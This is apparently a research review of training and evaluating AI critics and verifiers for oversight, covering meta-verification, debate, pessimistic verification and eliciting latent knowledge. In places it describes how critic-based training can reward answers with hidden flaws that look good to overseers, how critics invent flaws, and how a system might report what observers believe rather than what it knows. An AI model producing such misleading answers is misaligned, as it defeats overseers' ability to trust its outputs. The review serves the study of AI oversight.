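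Models that were better at writing proofs also tended to be better at rejecting flawed ones. On 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark, the correlation was 0.78 between models' proof-writing scores and their scores for rejecting flawed proofs, which took their reasons into account. But better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs, so proof-writing ability was a weak predictor of overall performance as a checker.

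A strong prover can still overlook kinds of errors that it seldom makes itself. Faulty reasoning or an incomplete structure caused 28 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failed proofs, but the model missed errors of these kinds in 99 of the 112 flawed proofs by others that it accepted. Part of this difference reflects which errors were in the proofs it had to check.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Rationale consistency covers every pair, so a model can't raise its score by skipping the hard ones, and extra complaints don't lower its score.

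The average mark on VerifierBench covers only the proofs that a model rejected. Each model is therefore graded on a slightly different set of proofs, and the models that attempt the most difficult cases are graded on the hardest set. False complaints also count against a model. A model could easily improve by the first measure and get worse by the second.

A fairer comparison would check which models gave the right reason on flawed proofs that all of them rejected, and separately on proofs that only the stricter models rejected. If stronger models did better on the shared proofs, their lower averages would come from attempting harder cases. The published averages don't allow this calculation. The models in the table also date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

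### Longer reasoning and larger models

A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer before it answers. When GPT-5.5's reasoning setting went from "high" to "xhigh", it rejected almost the same share of flawed proofs, but its score with reasons rose from 53.6 to 55.1. The gap narrowed slightly because its explanations improved.

*Counsel* (2026) gives similar evidence from critiques of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Human annotators marked each critique as right, as pointing to the right place but with poor reasoning, or as a complaint the model shouldn't have made. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote better critiques with more reasoning effort, for both customer-service tasks and data-analysis code.

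The better critic depended on the task. On the code, annotators fully endorsed 60 percent of gpt-oss-120b's critiques at high effort, compared with 43 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3. On customer service, Qwen3 led by 63 percent to 58. These figures cover only the critiques the models wrote, so they don't show how many flaws went unmentioned or how the critiques compare with verdicts given without explanation.

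Larger models can also reason correctly and still give the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten models judged each claim from the same evidence, and in 27 cases a model's written reasoning contradicted its own verdict. The reasoning supported the correct verdict in 19 of these cases. Three Qwen models produced 14 of the contradictions, including four from a model with 122 billion parameters, and in all 14 the reasoning was right and the verdict was wrong.

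## Can training make critiques name the real flaw?

Training can make critiques name real flaws more often, as long as someone or something can tell during training which critiques are valid. The methods that work reward the critic's reason as well as its verdict. Rewarding only the verdict doesn't have this effect, and in one experiment it made the critic's reasons worse.

### What a verdict reward leaves out

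Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the problem for mathematical proofs. Their team at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. If s is the score a mathematician gave and s′ is the verifier's, the verifier's reward is:

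1 − |s′ − s|

The earlier proof that the circle is the shortest curve around a given area never shows that a shortest curve exists. This gap is fatal, so s is 0. A verifier that scores the proof 0 earns the full reward of 1, whether it names this gap or makes up an algebra mistake. A verifier that names the gap but thinks it minor scores the proof 0.5 and earns only half as much as one that made up a mistake.

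The training method doesn't distinguish between the two verifiers that gave the proof a 0. It samples several critiques of the same proof and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose one of four critiques rejects the proof for the real gap, one rejects it for an invented mistake, and two accept it. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so training reinforces the critique that invents a mistake as much as the one that finds the real gap.

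That can do harm because finding the real flaw is harder than making one up. Binghai Wang and colleagues trained a judge of chatbot answers on verdicts alone, and its reasons got worse. The share of human experts' reasons that it recovered fell from 25.1 to 21.1 percent overall, and from 23.9 to 16.8 percent on creative writing. The share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. The researchers' explanation is that careful checking takes effort and brings little more reward than judging by superficial cues.

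### Marking the critique as well as the score

Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, which means checking whether the problems named in a critique exist and justify its verdict. They built it up in stages:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them.
2. They trained a first verifier with the score reward alone.
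3. Mathematicians marked that verifier's critiques 0, 0.5 or 1 for quality.
4. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these marks.
5. They then trained the verifier with both rewards multiplied together.

Leaving out a factor that checks the format, the new reward is:

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here m is the meta-verifier's mark. The table shows the reward for five critiques of the circle proof, assuming the meta-verifier follows its published instructions correctly.

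| Critique | Score given | Score reward | Meta-verifier's mark | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the real gap and an invented mistake | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented mistake | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the real gap but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, a critique that misses a fatal gap gets full marks from the meta-verifier, which is instructed to judge only the faults a critique names. A critique that names none therefore passes. That leaves the score reward to penalize the omission, which it does only in part. A verifier that overlooks a proof's single minor flaw still gets 0.5, and naming one of three fatal flaws gets the same reward as naming all three. The combined reward therefore does much more to discourage invented flaws than missed ones.

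With the combined reward, the average quality mark of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and it scored proofs as accurately as before. The gain is hard to interpret because the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured the improvement. The verifier may partly have learned what earns high marks from the meta-verifier. It could also have raised its marks by dropping its more doubtful complaints, which would make its critiques more truthful without naming any flaw it used to leave out. A stronger test would have mathematicians mark critiques from both versions of the verifier without knowing which version wrote them.

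Mathematicians graded the best proofs from the finished system, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it didn't fully solve, the system typically identified the genuine faults in its own proofs. This is encouraging, but without a comparison system trained on scores alone, we can't tell how much meta-verification contributed.

### A generator that approved its own proofs

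DeepSeek's generator, the model that writes the proofs, tended to declare a proof correct when it had to write and assess it in the same response, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. But it could improve a proof using outside criticism.

Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the generator for its self-assessment too:

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

In this formula, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives its own proof, and m is the score for the generator's critique of that proof.

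| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Calls it correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Invents a fatal flaw | 0.76 |
| Minor flaw | Names the flaw | 0.62 |
| Minor flaw | Calls it correct | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Names the flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Calls it correct | 0 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and an even higher reward for fixing it. It therefore does best if it looks for flaws and fixes them before giving its final answer.

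The generator's self-assessments became useful for choosing among its proofs. The researchers ran 32 separate attempts at each problem in an Olympiad-level set and let the generator pick its best proof by its own scores. The chosen proofs were much better than the average attempt, although the team's own verifier again graded them.

### Rewarding the reasons for a preference

A judge comparing two chatbot answers often picks the right one by luck, so rewarding correct verdicts gives a noisy training signal. The two Alibaba teams whose measurements appeared earlier both tried to fix this by also rewarding agreement with human experts' reasons, but they combined the two rewards differently.

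Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply. A wrong verdict earns nothing. A right verdict earns the average precision of the judge's ordered list of reasons:

AP = (1/H) × the sum, over each matched reason, of (matches so far) / (position in the list)

H is the number of reasons the experts gave. If the experts gave four and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its first two match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/2)/4, or 0.5, so the judge gets a higher reward for putting the important reasons first. An unmatched reason lowers the reward only if a matched one comes after it, so false complaints at the end of the list do not lower the reward.

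Zongqi Wang and colleagues add instead. Apart from a penalty for a badly formatted reply, their reward is:

- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique doesn't resemble the human one
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique's similarity score is above 0.5

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. A lucky guess still gets at least half of the maximum here, but under multiplication, if none of its reasons match, it gets nothing.

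Few preference datasets include human critiques, so Zongqi Wang and colleagues also trained a predictor, MetaRM, to estimate the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have given. Its inputs are the question, both answers and the judge's critique. When the judge's verdict is right and there is no human critique, the reward is 1 + max(0, r − 1), where r is MetaRM's estimate.

As the judge's critiques changed during training, a predictor trained only at the start became steadily less accurate, so the researchers kept updating MetaRM on the examples that had human critiques. With these updates, the judge did about as well as one trained with human critiques for every example. A judge rewarded for its reasons only on examples with human critiques, and for its verdicts alone on the rest, did worse than one never rewarded for its reasons.

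Both teams compared their judges with ones trained only on verdicts:

| Team | What they measured | Verdict reward only (%) | Verdict and reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binghai Wang and colleagues | Experts' reasons recovered, general test | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| | Experts' reasons recovered, creative writing | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| | Accuracy averaged over two benchmarks, larger judge | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| | Creative-writing score of a chatbot trained with the judge | 62.0 | 69.1 |
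| Zongqi Wang and colleagues | Accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks, smaller judge | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| | Coding problems solved when the judge picks from eight programs | 75.0 | 86.0 |
| | Head-to-head wins for a chatbot trained with the judge | 39.4 | 52.3 |

The 37.2 percent is a real improvement on the untrained model's 25.1 percent. On creative writing, which wasn't part of the training, the combined reward raised the judge's score by only 1.4 points. Its main benefit there was preventing the decline that verdict-only training caused. These measurements are less circular than DeepSeek's, because human experts wrote the reference reasons and a different model did the matching.

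Zongqi Wang and colleagues' accuracy gain is smaller than their table shows. They report an average of 64.8 percent for their judge, but the seven scores beside it average 63.4 percent.

Their coding result is more striking. Letting the verdict-only judge choose among eight programs from the underlying model gave slightly worse results than taking a single program, which was right 77.1 percent of the time. They also tested the critiques directly by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite answers using only the critiques' recommendations. The rewritten programs were right 87.2 percent of the time with critiques from the judge trained on reasons and 82.3 percent with critiques from the verdict-only judge. On mathematics the difference was only 1.4 points.

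Rewarding a judge model only for its reasons, and not for its verdicts, also fails. When Binghai Wang and colleagues tried it, the judge began to choose answers that its reasons didn't support.

### Cheaper substitutes for written reasons

Explanations written by experts are expensive, so some researchers reward things that are easier to check. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained critics to report the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. People supplied some of the step labels. To produce others, the researchers generated repeated continuations of the solution, much as Subhnil and colleagues did, and marked the first error at the step after which no continuation reached the right answer.

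A critique can give the correct step number but a false reason, as in one example the researchers showcase. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even numbers. The solution calls the first number x and writes 4x + 12 = y². Its second step claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be multiples of 4. The researchers mark that step as wrong, and their trained critic rejects it, incorrectly arguing that y only has to be even.

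The claim is true. Writing y as 2k gives x = k² − 3. Since x is even, k must be odd, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. The smallest case is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, where y is 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. The step may deserve criticism for lacking a proper justification, but the critic's objection is false because it doesn't account for x being even. A reward for the step number would still give the critique full credit.

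For images, *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) reports better results when the critic draws a box around the faulty area than when it explains the fault in words, as long as training treats the verdict and the reason as separate objectives. A box is easy to check, but checking it, like checking a step number, doesn't test the critic's explanation of the fault.

Another option is to reward a critique when it leads to a correct revision. In *Critique-RL*, rewarding the critic whenever the revised answer was right made it too cautious, so its critiques preserved right answers but did little to fix wrong ones. Giving the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one made the critic too aggressive, and its critiques made more right answers wrong.

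The remedy was to train the critic first on verdicts, then on revisions while keeping a smaller reward for verdicts. On competition mathematics, a critic with 7 billion parameters judged 85.2 percent of answers correctly and raised the share of right answers to 58.4 percent after revision. A method that rewarded only revisions reached 71.4 and 53.9 percent on the same measures. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found the same pattern in a system that builds web pages, where training in stages worked better than mixing both rewards from the start.

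This approach needs no expert critiques, only answers that a program can check. But a model can correct an answer without identifying the flaw, so the approach rewards useful critiques even when they are inaccurate.

### Eight checks of the same proof

Kong and colleagues trained a proof checker alongside the benchmark described earlier. They had about 2,000 proofs with experts' notes. Their meta-verifier can use those notes to judge complaints, whereas DeepSeek's has to judge them without notes.

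They tested each stage of training on 94 proofs that they had kept out of the training data:

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Rewarded for agreement with the experts' reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| With more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| With repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 |
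| Accepting only if eight separate checks all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 |

Rewarding the critiques' reasons improved their verdicts, which it hadn't done for DeepSeek. The gain on flawed proofs was 4.8 percentage points, which would be fewer than five proofs even if all 94 were flawed. The comparison covers only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the reasons also improved.

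Changing the training examples produced the biggest gain for valid proofs. Most of the expert-labelled proofs were flawed, and the checker had learned to reject too many proofs. The researchers had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, kept about 1,200 that strong models accepted, and added them to the training data.

The final step, running the checker eight times and rejecting a proof if any run reports an error, is called pessimistic verification. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain why it works better than a majority vote. If each check has a 30 percent chance of spotting a subtle error, a majority of five independent checks will spot it only 16 percent of the time, but at least one will spot it 83 percent of the time.

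False alarms accumulate in the same way. Kong and colleagues' checker wrongly rejects 18.6 percent of valid proofs on a single run. If the runs were independent, eight of them would together reject about 81 percent of valid proofs and catch practically every flawed one. In fact, eight runs reject 20.6 percent of valid proofs and catch 85.0 percent of flawed ones, so the checker mostly makes the same mistakes each time. Repetition therefore adds few false alarms, but it also misses flaws that independent runs would catch.

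Whether extra checks are worthwhile depends on what share of proofs are flawed. Going from one check to eight catches another 8 percent of flawed proofs and rejects another 2 percent of valid ones. If half of 1,000 proofs are flawed, it catches 40 more flawed proofs and rejects 10 more valid ones. If only 5 percent are flawed, it catches 4 more flawed proofs and rejects 19 more valid ones. The two numbers are equal when 20 percent are flawed.

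Some apparent false alarms are real errors that human graders missed. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases where their repeated checks had rejected a proof that graders had passed. The model had found a critical error in 8 of 10 cases from Gemini 3 Pro and 9 of 20 from GPT-5. For a small Qwen3 model, 18 of 20 complaints were nonsense. With a strong critic, repeated checking therefore rejects fewer correct proofs than the benchmark figures suggest, but this doesn't hold for a weak one.

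### Bugs caught and bugs invented

OpenAI encountered the same trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a code critic that McAleese and colleagues trained on deliberately inserted bugs. Contractors tested each bug on an existing critic, aiming for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the sabotaged code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT's reward model on these rankings.

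CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. The researchers estimated that a model without CriticGPT's special training would need roughly 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to do as well.

Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented problems and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance with a search over 28 candidate critiques. It keeps the one with the highest value of:

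reward model's score + b × number of passages criticized

Suppose one critique criticizes two passages and scores 1.0, and another criticizes five and scores 0.4. Adding b for each passage gives totals of 1.2 and 0.9 when b is 0.1, so the search keeps the short critique. When b is 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it keeps the long one. The researchers could choose any balance, but they didn't know which would be best for training other models.

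For a code reviewer that people use every day, OpenAI later decided to favor accuracy. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, propose that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Here p is the chance that the comment is correct. If a real bug would waste an hour, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, the reviewer should comment whenever p is above 21 percent. If the flaw would waste only 6 minutes, p has to be above 94 percent. A reviewer that follows this rule will leave out some flaws it suspects, so part of the gap between its verdicts and its critiques would be deliberate.

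Trębacz and colleagues want a checker that supplies rewards during training to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms. Because they want the opposite from the other model, they train the two separately, and they warn that a single model for both jobs could fail at both.

### Somebody has to recognize a valid critique

Each of these methods depends on having a way to tell a good critique from a bad one. DeepSeek had mathematicians mark critiques, while both Alibaba teams and Kong and colleagues compared critiques with experts' reasons. OpenAI's contractors knew about the bugs because they had inserted them. *Critique-RL* avoids judging critiques, but it needs an answer key.

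Shao and colleagues argue that this requirement is manageable, because reviewing a named problem is easier than finding it. In their last two rounds of training, they used no human labels. They ran many checks on each new proof and had the model review every complaint. If enough of the harshest critiques held up, the proof got the score those critiques had given it. If no check produced a valid complaint, the proof counted as correct. In spot checks, the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every check misses a flaw, the proof is labeled correct and the next verifier is trained to accept it.

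Human references can have the same effect. A critic trained to agree with the graders in Huang and colleagues' study would have lost reward for reporting the critical errors the graders missed.

When a verifier wrongly accepts some responses, more training of the same kind won't reveal the mistakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what the trainers observe during training is generally not enough to detect them. For example, if a meta-verifier approves every complaint that a proof "needs more justification at step 4", the rewards are the same whether all of those complaints are valid or only half are.

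Moya and colleagues' solution is to add audits, in which a source outside the training loop checks whether some of the accepted responses are correct. They show that a correction based on these audits can make accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's mistaken rewards. For critiques, the auditor would have to know which of the named flaws are real.

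## What follows for oversight that relies on critiques?

A valid objection from an AI critic is strong evidence against an answer, but the lack of one is only weak evidence in its favor. In recent experiments, critics helped weaker judges reject wrong answers, provided that the critic knew more than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. But critics in those experiments endorsed 22 to 53 percent of the wrong answers they saw. Developers who train a model on answers that such critics don't object to risk rewarding the flaws that the critics can't explain.

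### How training can reward flaws that nobody explains

Saunders and colleagues considered a task on which people can judge answers only with the help of critiques. Suppose a model can write a good answer and a worse one, but can't explain what is wrong with the worse one. Its supervisor then has no reason to prefer the good answer, so training doesn't discourage the worse one, and encourages it if it looks better. The model ends up writing answers that look good to people but aren't. To avoid this, the researchers wanted a model's critiques to be at least as good as its answers, though they called the whole argument highly speculative.

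How much harm this does depends on how many sound answers compete with the flawed ones. In this invented example, the critic always exposes obvious flaws and never exposes hidden ones:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 60% | 5% |
| Answers with an obvious flaw | 30% | 85% |
| Answers with a hidden flaw | 10% | 10% |
| Flawed share of the answers that survive the critic | 14% | 67% |

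The critic exposes almost 90 percent of the flawed answers to the hard question, compared with 75 percent for the easy one. But two thirds of the answers to the hard question that pass the critic are still flawed, because the model rarely writes one without flaws. Training the model on the answers that pass would mostly teach it to produce flaws the critic misses.

A critic that can hardly ever explain certain kinds of flaw does more damage than one that misses flaws at random. A critic that misses at random will catch the same kind of flaw on another occasion, so training still discourages that flaw, only more slowly.

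The 2022 measurements don't show that critiques were good enough to prevent this. Selecting answers by critiques beat taking a single answer, but best-of-N selection will do that as long as the critiques are better than chance. A critic that explains one flaw in ten would be enough, if a person throws out the false complaints.

Closing the CD gap is a more ambitious goal. If a model could explain every flaw it detects, people could notice misleading answers whenever the model detected them. They would still miss the flaws it doesn't detect, and they would have to recognize which critiques are valid. Incomplete critiques can still be useful. In the 2022 study, they helped labelers find about 50 percent more flaws.

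### Why not train on the verdicts?

If verdicts are more accurate than critiques, developers could leave out the critiques and reward whatever the discriminator approves. Saunders and colleagues ran a test whose result favors this approach.

They were interested in debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge. In a simple version, a model answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and a person accepts the answer only if the critique isn't helpful. The test replaced the person with the model's own helpfulness score:

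1. The researchers took pairs of summaries, one honest and one that a labeler had written to mislead.
2. Their largest model wrote several critiques of each summary.
3. The model scored the critiques, and the highest score became the case against that summary.
4. The researchers checked how often these scores picked out the honest summary, and compared this with the model's direct verdicts.

Choosing from more critiques improved the results, but they never matched those of the direct verdicts and seemed to level off. The same person wrote both summaries in each pair, so the discriminator probably didn't do better by recognizing careless labelers.

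The result has limited bearing on human oversight because no person judged the critiques. The helpfulness score also ignored how serious a flaw was, which may have hurt the critiques' performance. Saunders and colleagues noted that their labelers' mistakes may have come mostly from occasional carelessness. A discriminator with enough data can learn to ignore such mistakes. Saunders and colleagues expected critiques to have more of an advantage where people make systematic mistakes.

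One example of a consistent error is a common security hole that no programmer knows about. Labelers will mark code containing it as safe, so a discriminator trained on their labels will learn to approve it. A critic might still describe the hole, because it has learned to write critiques that people can confirm, and a programmer who reads the description can check that the hole is there. Choosing the code the discriminator rates highest would do nothing to remove the hole. If the labels favor misleading answers, choosing by the discriminator's scores will select for misleading answers, even when the generator isn't good at misleading anyone by itself.

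Developers can still use verdicts where the labels are reliable, such as for programs with thorough tests. Saunders and colleagues gave two reasons to work on critiques anyway. First, developers who get used to training on outcomes will be tempted to use a convenient substitute when the real outcome is slow or expensive to observe, as in a long research project. Second, they will have little idea how the resulting system behaves on new kinds of tasks. Critiques also give people something to check, which bare verdicts do not.

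These are reasons to keep critiques available, but they aren't evidence that training on critiques gives better results. Developers can also reward both detecting flaws and explaining them correctly, as DeepSeek did with meta-verification.

### When the model can't or won't explain

The argument so far assumes that a model can put its reasons into words and that training can get it to do so. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the second assumption. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond that people can see only through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens, the system may have detected that the diamond is gone while everyone watching the camera believes it is safe.

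People could train the system to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where they know the answer. But the system could fit those cases equally well by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. These two methods give different answers only when the camera misleads people, and those cases aren't in the training data because nobody can label them correctly.

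A critic trained on human ratings can learn to name real flaws or to name whatever people will accept as flaws. More accurate verdicts don't remove the problem, because a discriminator or probe trained on human labels can also learn to predict human opinion.

In *Debate Update*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which even an honest and willing critic fails because it can't find the faulty step in an argument it knows is wrong.

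The earlier remainder test for composite numbers illustrates this. Suppose a debater claims that a three-hundred-digit number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. If the number is actually composite, at least one of these assertions is false, and the critic can be sure of that after running the test. But to identify a false assertion, the critic would have to find a factor, which may take far more computation than it has.

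If the judge asks the critic to pick a range, the debater can divide that range in the same way, and the two can repeat this until the range is small enough for the judge to check. By then the critic will almost certainly have picked a range that contains no factor, so it will lose. The debater doesn't need to know where the factors are either.

A judge who understood the remainder test could accept it as proof that the number isn't prime and ignore the ranges. The problem is worse when the critic's own reason for doubt is as hard to check as the argument it rejects. People would then have to weigh a detailed argument against an unexplained verdict. This is an extreme form of the 3-SAT case, where a model could have good reason to suspect that some clause fails without knowing which one.

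Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the two models repeat the process on that claim. The estimator can therefore lower its probability slightly for every step without having to locate the error.

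Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can provably win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. One important assumption is stability, which means that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The argument about the million ranges isn't stable. If every range looked equally likely to contain the only small factor, the estimator would lower the probability of each range's claim by just one millionth, yet one false claim is enough to make the whole conclusion false.

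The method therefore works only if true answers have stable arguments that the prover can find. A proof about the protocol can't show how many hard research questions have such arguments.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Researchers can more easily test whether critiques help in practice. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model answers a problem, and the same model, acting as critic, agrees or disagrees with the answer and argues its case. A weaker model, the judge, reads all of this and decides whether the answer is right. For comparison, the judge also decides after the first model has defended its answer without a critic.

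The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples of colored grids. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for recognizing right and wrong answers. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

| Answering model / judge | Problems | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
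|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one.

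One program in the first pair was supposed to build a tree, a branching diagram, with a given total size. Without a critic, the judge checked the program against the examples in the problem and approved it. When the critic pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree, the judge made up its own test with three nodes, found that the program failed, and rejected it.

The judge in the gpt-oss pair did the opposite and dismissed a critique that had found a real flaw. The program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic identified that case, although it slightly misstated the output. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99 percent confidence.

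The critics also invented problems. One traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that reduces a counter, and concluded the output was wrong. When the other side pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. Another critic solved a puzzle correctly but misread one cell in the answer grid and insisted that it contained an illegal color.

The successful results are hard to explain by the judge simply having more text to read. When a second model replaced the critic and defended its own answer, the judge did no better in one pair of Qwen models and worse in the other. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than later rounds of argument. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a single independent critique than for debate.

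The benefit depended heavily on the judge. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pair with a model as large as the critic, the gain fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the stronger judge needed less help. With the original judge and simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points. The larger gain with the weaker judge is moderately encouraging for human oversight, where the hope is to help people judge models that know more than they do. But a supervisor has to be able to check the critique, and the researchers had only five pairs from which to work out when critics help. They also say that the existing analysis of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their set-up, so their success doesn't show that debate can overcome that problem.

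### Judging claims about work beyond one's ability

A supervisor may be able to judge a critique without being able to solve the problem. Marro, Yu and colleagues built a mathematics test on this idea in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). Eight models wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answered each other's questions and criticized the answers. The test has no answer key. An answer counts as right unless the judges uphold a critic's objection to it.

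A critic could object that an answer contained an error, or that it left out so much that nobody could check it in a reasonable time. A panel of models judged the objections, and people with advanced degrees settled those the panel disagreed on. Allowing objections about missing detail partly defends against obfuscated arguments, because a critic can win without finding the faulty step. But it also means that correct answers can fail if they are badly explained.

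GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered only 15.7 percent of the questions correctly, but its judgments about critiques agreed with those of the much stronger GPT-5.4 in 95.3 percent of cases. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4's judgments as a stand-in for the truth. All eight models agreed with them in between 88 and 96 percent of cases. If people can judge critiques this well when models are far more capable than they are, they could supervise work that they couldn't produce.

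However, high agreement may have been easy to reach. In the main experiment, critics raised about 620 objections to answers. The panels unanimously upheld 566 of these and rejected only 10, and the other 44 went to people. A judge that upheld every objection without reading it would have agreed with at least 91 percent of the outcomes. If the critiques in the comparison with GPT-5.4 were a similar mix, the 95.3 percent agreement is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 could spot a false objection.

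GPT-3.5 also made a mistake in a case that Marro and colleagues use to show their labelling screen. The critic had correctly pointed out that an answer misnamed a mathematical quantity, and the answering model had admitted the error. GPT-3.5 ruled against the critic, even though it explained that the admission showed the critique was valid.

The final ranking of the models hardly changed when weak models replaced people as judges. This is limited evidence that weak models can do the job, because people had decided only 61 claims in the main experiment, while the ranking was based on 1,897 attempts to answer a question. A more demanding test would use equal numbers of true and false objections, all plausible.

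The approach suits mathematics and programming, where a counterexample or a failed test can expose an error without anyone having to follow the entire solution. Marro and colleagues don't expect it to work as well for subjective judgments, or for some claims that something exists when the argument gives no example.

### What a critic's silence means

A confirmed error shows that something in an answer is wrong, but Marro and colleagues note that an answer may still be incorrect even if critics find nothing. How reassuring it is when critics find nothing depends on how many flawed answers they let through.

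*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports how often each critic agreed with right and wrong answers. The percentages below are estimates calculated from those rates.

| Critic | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers it endorsed | Endorsed answers that were wrong | Rejected answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 22% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 51% | 26% | 8% |
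| gpt-oss-120b | 32% | 53% | 21% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 26% | 27% | 9% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 35% | 37% | 19% | 33% |

An endorsement was some evidence that an answer was right. When Gemini 3.1 Pro approved an answer, the chance that it was wrong fell from 38 to 12 percent. But Claude Opus 4.6 endorsed half of the wrong answers it saw, and a quarter of the answers it endorsed were wrong. These critics had to say whether they agreed with an answer. If a critic isn't asked for a verdict, the absence of an objection could be even weaker evidence that the answer is right.

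The critic's rejections weren't always right either, but a person can check the reasons for them. An endorsement usually leaves less to check, because the critic is claiming that the answer has no flaws.

The figures also come from models that hadn't been trained to get answers past these critics. Training on the critics' approval could raise the share of approved answers that have hidden flaws, as in the invented example above. A user who asks for twenty answers and keeps the only one the critic doesn't object to creates the same problem on a smaller scale. In either case, the critic's past record would make it look more reliable than it is.

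Marro and colleagues also looked for wrong answers among those that nobody had proved wrong. They had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of these answers to the same question could both be true. It found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The contradiction rate was 14.5 to 18.3 percent for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4 percent for pairs of answers from the four strongest models.

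The low rate for strong models is encouraging, but it doesn't show that nearly all their surviving answers were correct, because the comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake that both models made.

### Measuring what a critic leaves out

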